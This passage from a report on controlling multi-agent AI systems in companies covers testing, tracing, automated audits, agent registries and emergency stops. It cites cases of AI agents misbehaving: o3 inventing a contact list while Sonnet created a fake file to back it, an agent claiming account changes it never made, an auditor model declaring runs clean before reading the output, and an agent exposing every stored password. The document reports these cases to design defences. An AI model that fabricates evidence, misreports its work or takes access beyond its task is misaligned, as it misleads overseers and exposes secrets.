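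Reid and colleagues organize their advice around validity, which means whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it. A test may be invalid because it leaves out important situations, measures the wrong thing, or produces results that don't carry over to real work. Ma and colleagues' keyword test for useful answers measured the wrong thing, since an answer could pass without any help from the specialist agent.

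For failures that do appear in simulation, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of 10, a company that observed a rate of 0.5% would plan for 5%. The choice of factor is a judgment, and the method gives an estimate of zero for any failure that never appeared. It would be safer to apply the factor to the highest rate consistent with the data. No failures in 300 runs is consistent with a rate of up to 1%, so a factor of 10 gives 10%.

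Testers can also save time by provoking rare failures instead of waiting for them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests making agents unavailable, delaying responses, corrupting messages and returning contradictory tool results. A tester looking for outdated reads could pause one agent for ten minutes between its look-up and its write while the others continue. Every run would then include the kind of delay that exposed the DynamoDB race, so engineers couldn't use the failure rate to estimate how often the failure occurs in ordinary work.

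### Following one action across owners

Even good testing will miss some failures, and engineers then have to reconstruct what happened. The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, shows how hard reconstructing events can be for the agents themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how four of them were organizing an event in mid-2025 when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of 93 entries. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

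A label listing the file's creator and supporting evidence would have made the mistake much easier to find. Tracing an action across agents with different owners requires similar information about every step.

| What to record | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| An identifier for the original request, passed to every agent that works on it | Which actions belong together |
| The running agent, its owner, and the version of its model and instructions | Who is responsible and what the agent had to do |
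| The earlier action that led to this one | Who asked for it |
| The version of each record the agent read | Whether its information was out of date |
| The old and new value of each change | What happened and how to undo it |
| The permission used, and the person it was used for | Whether the action was allowed |
| The result, including timeouts and refusals | Whether the action took effect |

The identifier should distinguish between running copies of one agent, since ten copies of a support agent may be working on different customers.

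Conventional software already passes such identifiers along. Under Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, a program adds one to each web request, and the next program copies it into its own requests. This works well for delegation but not for shared records. In the Kubernetes canary case, the release agent read a faulty image setting directly from the cluster. The repair agent never sent the release agent a message, so no identifier passed between them.

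The database therefore has to store, with each version of a record, the identifier of the action that wrote it. If the faulty setting was version 7 and the repair created version 8, an engineer could search for everything that relied on version 7 and find the canary. Version numbers also order events more reliably than clock times, because the clocks on two machines may differ by more than the time between two writes.

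*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests logging both each message and what each agent inferred from it. This can help locate a misunderstanding, but Reid and colleagues caution that an agent's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its action. The record of a tool call is stronger evidence than the agent's explanation.

Companies mostly have to build their own records of what their agents do. Dantuluri and Sundi found that none of the four agent technologies they reviewed, including the Model Context Protocol, keeps a complete, tamper-evident record of actions by default. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends one log for all exchanges between agents, which the agents can't alter. If that log contained every message in full, it would also contain any salaries and performance ratings the agents exchanged. To avoid this, a company can keep only identifiers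 and version numbers in the shared log and leave the message contents in each owner's system, under the original access rules.

Even a complete trace may not show which agent caused a failure. If two payments are each permitted but together exceed a cap, the trace shows nothing wrong with either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this diffuse causation and concludes that only the agents as a group can be held responsible. Asking who should have been checking the total is more useful to a company.

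### An automated auditor

Reading long traces by hand is slow, so Ma and colleagues built an auditing agent to do it. The auditor receives the messages, tool calls, results and company documents from one run, but not the simulation's code or the answer key. For each failure it reports, it must identify the boundary between agents where the rule broke, the path the problem took, the harm, and a repair. It must support its claims by citing specific steps in the trace.

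The researchers tested it on 100 runs, 44 of which contained the failure that the workflow was designed to provoke. The table compares the full procedure, which uses four models, with a short prompt that asked GPT-5.6 Sol to report problems in ordinary text.

| Auditor | Reported a problem, 44 runs with the target failure | Reported a problem, 56 other runs | Findings with checkable citations |
|---|---|---|---|
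| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simple prompt | 44 | 42 | 42 of 87 |

Models noticed that something had gone wrong just as well with the simple prompt as with the full procedure. Reports from the simple prompt also quoted the traces often, but only 46 of their 87 findings tied the evidence to identifiable steps. The full procedure came with a fixed report format, search tools and a check before submission, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Grok scored low because it issued commands to inspect the trace and then declared the run clean before the output arrived.

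A citation counts as checkable if the step exists, the quotation matches it word for word, and any link it cites between agents is consistent with the record. A checkable citation doesn't prove the diagnosis, because an auditor could correctly cite two payments and wrongly conclude that the second agent ignored the first payment, when that agent had never seen it. Ma and colleagues therefore assess separately whether the cited steps support the claim. In one assessment, a model that didn't know which version of the auditor had written each report accepted all 37 findings from the original audit on runs without the target failure. This could mean that the findings were well supported or that the model accepted findings too easily.

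Findings on those runs weren't necessarily false alarms, because a run could avoid the target failure but fail in another way. In one compensation run that stayed under the cap, an agent that couldn't change accounts recorded that it had granted the customer a $49.99 rate lock and priority support. A second agent told the customer that the priority flag was in place. The account history showed no such change.

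The auditor also examined 100 new runs of the repaired workflows and reported 30 problems other than the target failures. The researchers classified 14 as other interaction risks, 14 as operational failures and two as unproven leads. Eight of the operational failures came from the incident review, mainly because the repair blocked well-supported explanations and agents couldn't finish their reports. The researchers had to revise the repair. A team that retests a repair should therefore check both that the old failure is gone and that agents can still do their ordinary work.

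The auditor reported 29 problems, all with checkable citations, in 100 traces of other developers' systems from the MAST collection. In one case, an agent needed an access token for a single service. Another agent responded by looking up every stored password, which put the passwords for nine services into the shared record.

Auditing every task would be expensive. The average audit took about seven minutes and 304,000 input tokens, so a company with 240 agent tasks an hour would need about 29 audits running at all times and 73 million tokens an hour. It makes more sense to use ordinary code to check every payment total and permission, and to run the auditor only on failures and a random sample. The auditor also needs the complete record of a run, which separately owned agents seldom leave.

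### Registries, reviews and resource owners

Few organizations have a complete list of their agents, partly because someone has to remember to add each one. The Australian Signals Directorate proposes giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and having shared systems deny access to any agent or key that isn't in a registry. It also proposes regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. An unregistered agent can still get in by using an employee's login, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agents never run under borrowed or shared credentials. It also recommends linking each identity to a named person responsible for the agent.

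The registry can also hold the information for the map, including what each agent reads and changes, which agents it can call, and how to stop it. A team asking for write access to a record would then see who else uses it, and could test its agent together with theirs.

The English Wikipedia has reviewed bots in this way for years:

1. The owner files a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will run and how fast it will edit.
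2. Members of the Bot Approvals Group and other volunteers ask questions and raise objections.
3. The group usually approves a short trial, often of about 50 edits on the live site, and volunteers inspect the results.
4. If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot for that task. A completely new task normally needs a new request.

The trial runs alongside all the other bots, so some conflicts can appear before the bot has done much damage. But 50 edits without a problem are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. The trial might also end before a slow bot such as FrescoBot next runs.

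Wikipedia therefore keeps some controls after approval. Bots with non-urgent tasks should make only about one edit every ten seconds, which gives people time to notice mistakes. A bot loses its status if both it and its owner have been inactive for two years. A company could apply the same rule to agents whose owners have left.

This kind of review takes people's time, so a company with 1,200 agents can't hold a public discussion about each one. It could reserve the full process for agents that change widely used records, and approve read-only agents after a quick check of what they can disclose. Software can detect changes to an approved agent's instructions, but somebody must decide which changes are large enough to need a new review.

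Each shared resource needs one responsible owner, even if every agent already has one. Otherwise, five people could each be responsible for one agent that makes payments while nobody is responsible for the total. The owner of customer credit, for example, would set the cap, run the payment function, decide which agents can use it and set their request quotas. This person would also define what the fields mean. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a label such as "authorised" or "deadline" can mean different things to different organizations, which for this purpose can include teams within one business.

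Resource owners may refuse requests too often because they get the blame when an agent damages their records but little credit when it saves another team time. Teams therefore need a way to appeal refusals.

### Emergency stops that reach delegated work

The European Union has had rules for testing and stopping trading algorithms since January 2018. Its Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms to test new algorithms and substantial updates in an environment separate from live trading, and to check that they work properly with the exchange's systems. Before release, the firm must set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions and on the number of markets it trades in. Someone chosen by senior management must authorize the release. Each year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

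The firm must also have what the regulation calls "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds, and compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does.

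These rules cover much of what Knight Capital lacked in 2012. They don't require a firm to test its algorithms against its rivals' algorithms, which are secret. A company with many internal agents has an advantage here because it can test them all together.

The kill function cancels outstanding orders, whereas switching off the program that sent them could leave them in the market. An emergency stop for agents has to go further in the same way:

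1. Shared systems stop accepting the agent's credential and any credentials that derive from it.
2. Every agent that is working on its behalf receives the stop as well.
3. Software cancels its queued actions, scheduled jobs and background programs.
4. The agent's owner gets a list of what it had finished, what it had started and what can't be undone.

A stop command passed from agent to agent can fail, because an agent that has crashed can't relay it to its helpers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore also recommends time limits, after which agents shut down by themselves, and caps on how many helpers can run at once. Background programs are easy to overlook, like the two that an agent left running in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment.

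A company should also be able to stop all automated changes to one resource, such as customer credit or a cloud account. The shared system itself blocks the changes, so the stop also covers unregistered agents and untraced delegated work. It also interrupts agents that weren't causing problems, some of which may be needed in an emergency, such as one that keeps spare servers running. Owners need to decide in advance which agents to exempt, and to rehearse both the stop and the restart, when all the agents may resume at once.

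### Government guidance in 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is detailed, but it mostly concerns attackers, and many interaction failures happen without an attacker. Its most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but many companies already use them for more than that. It also suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adds a human only when the stakes are high. This recommendation looks weak given research on correlated errors, because agents that run on similar models may all approve the same mistake.

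More specific US guidance isn't ready. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans a set of security controls for systems with several agents, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on October 20, 2026, still lists this only as a proposed use case. (The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term.) The only outline on the page so far is for predictive AI.

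Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority moved faster, publishing a framework for agents in January 2026 and updating it in May. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update includes case studies of how organizations handle multi-agent systems and agents from third parties.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for standard agent identifiers, tests of agents interacting with one another, automated containment and incident reporting. It mainly addresses agents from different organizations, but incident reports would also help within a single company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that public databases mostly contain dramatic failures, while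 companies keep subtler ones private.

### A central coordinator or local rules

A company can route its agents' requests through one coordinator, or give each agent rules to apply on its own. The best argument for a coordinator is that some failures are invisible to any single agent. A support agent can't tell from its own payments that a customer has reached a shared cap, and an agent rewriting a program in Go can't tell that two others are rewriting it in different languages. A coordinator that receives all the requests can catch both problems before any damage occurs. It also gives the company one place to change a rule. Experiments offer some support for using a coordinator. Teams of coding agents failed far fewer tests when a program assigned their tasks than when they chose for themselves.

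A coordinator can become a bottleneck suddenly. Suppose it uses a language model and takes an average of two seconds per request, so it can handle μ = 1,800 requests an hour. Suppose also that each agent sends 30 requests an hour, for a total of λ requests an hour from all agents. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average request takes 1/(μ − λ) hours, including the wait, by a standard queueing formula.

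| Agents | Requests per hour | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 6 seconds |
| 55 | 1,650 | 24 seconds |
| 58 | 1,740 | 1 minute |
| 60 | 1,800 | Keeps growing |

Ordinary code that answers in a few milliseconds avoids this problem, so a coordinator should use a language model only for unusual cases.

It would still be a single point of failure, as Google's Service Control was in the June 2025 outage. Running several copies helps, but the copies then have to coordinate. A race condition between two of AWS's DNS Enactors started the DynamoDB outage.

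A central coordinator may also lack authority. Many companies run several orchestration platforms, so the coordinator may control only some of the agents. If the IT department runs it, the finance department may not accept its decisions. If the coordinator can hold up work but can't settle disputes, it adds delays without solving the problem.

The internet is probably the best argument for local rules. Each computer sets its own rate for sending data, without a central coordinator. Under the most common protocol, a sender gradually speeds up, then cuts its rate sharply when it detects lost data. Billions of devices share the network this way. A new device can join without permission, and the others keep working if one fails.

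This works because each sender can detect congestion by itself and nearly all of them follow similar rules. Agents can meet these conditions when they retry failed requests or spread out their starting times, but not when they share a spending cap, because one agent can't notice another's payment without looking it up. Local rules can protect the cap only through fixed quotas. Local rules also depend on everyone's cooperation, and they can be bad rules, like the one followed by the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue.

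The choice between central control and leaving decisions to the agents can therefore differ by resource. A payment ledger can enforce the cap on credit and a single controller can set the number of servers, while agents handle retries and delays themselves. If the ledger fails, payments stop, but agents can still answer tickets.

Deciding where to check permissions is harder. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking every request at a central decision point, but also warns against single points of failure. A company can write its policy centrally and let each system check a local copy, which keeps working during an outage. But the copy may be out of date, so an agent could keep using a permission for some minutes after losing it. That delay may be acceptable for reading the staff directory but not for changing bank details.

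Separate controls also leave a gap when a task involves two resources. If an agent tries to refund a customer and cancel the contract, the ledger may accept the refund while the contract system rejects the cancellation. Both systems have enforced their own rules correctly, but the customer now has both the refund and the service. No one is responsible for that combined result unless the company has assigned someone.
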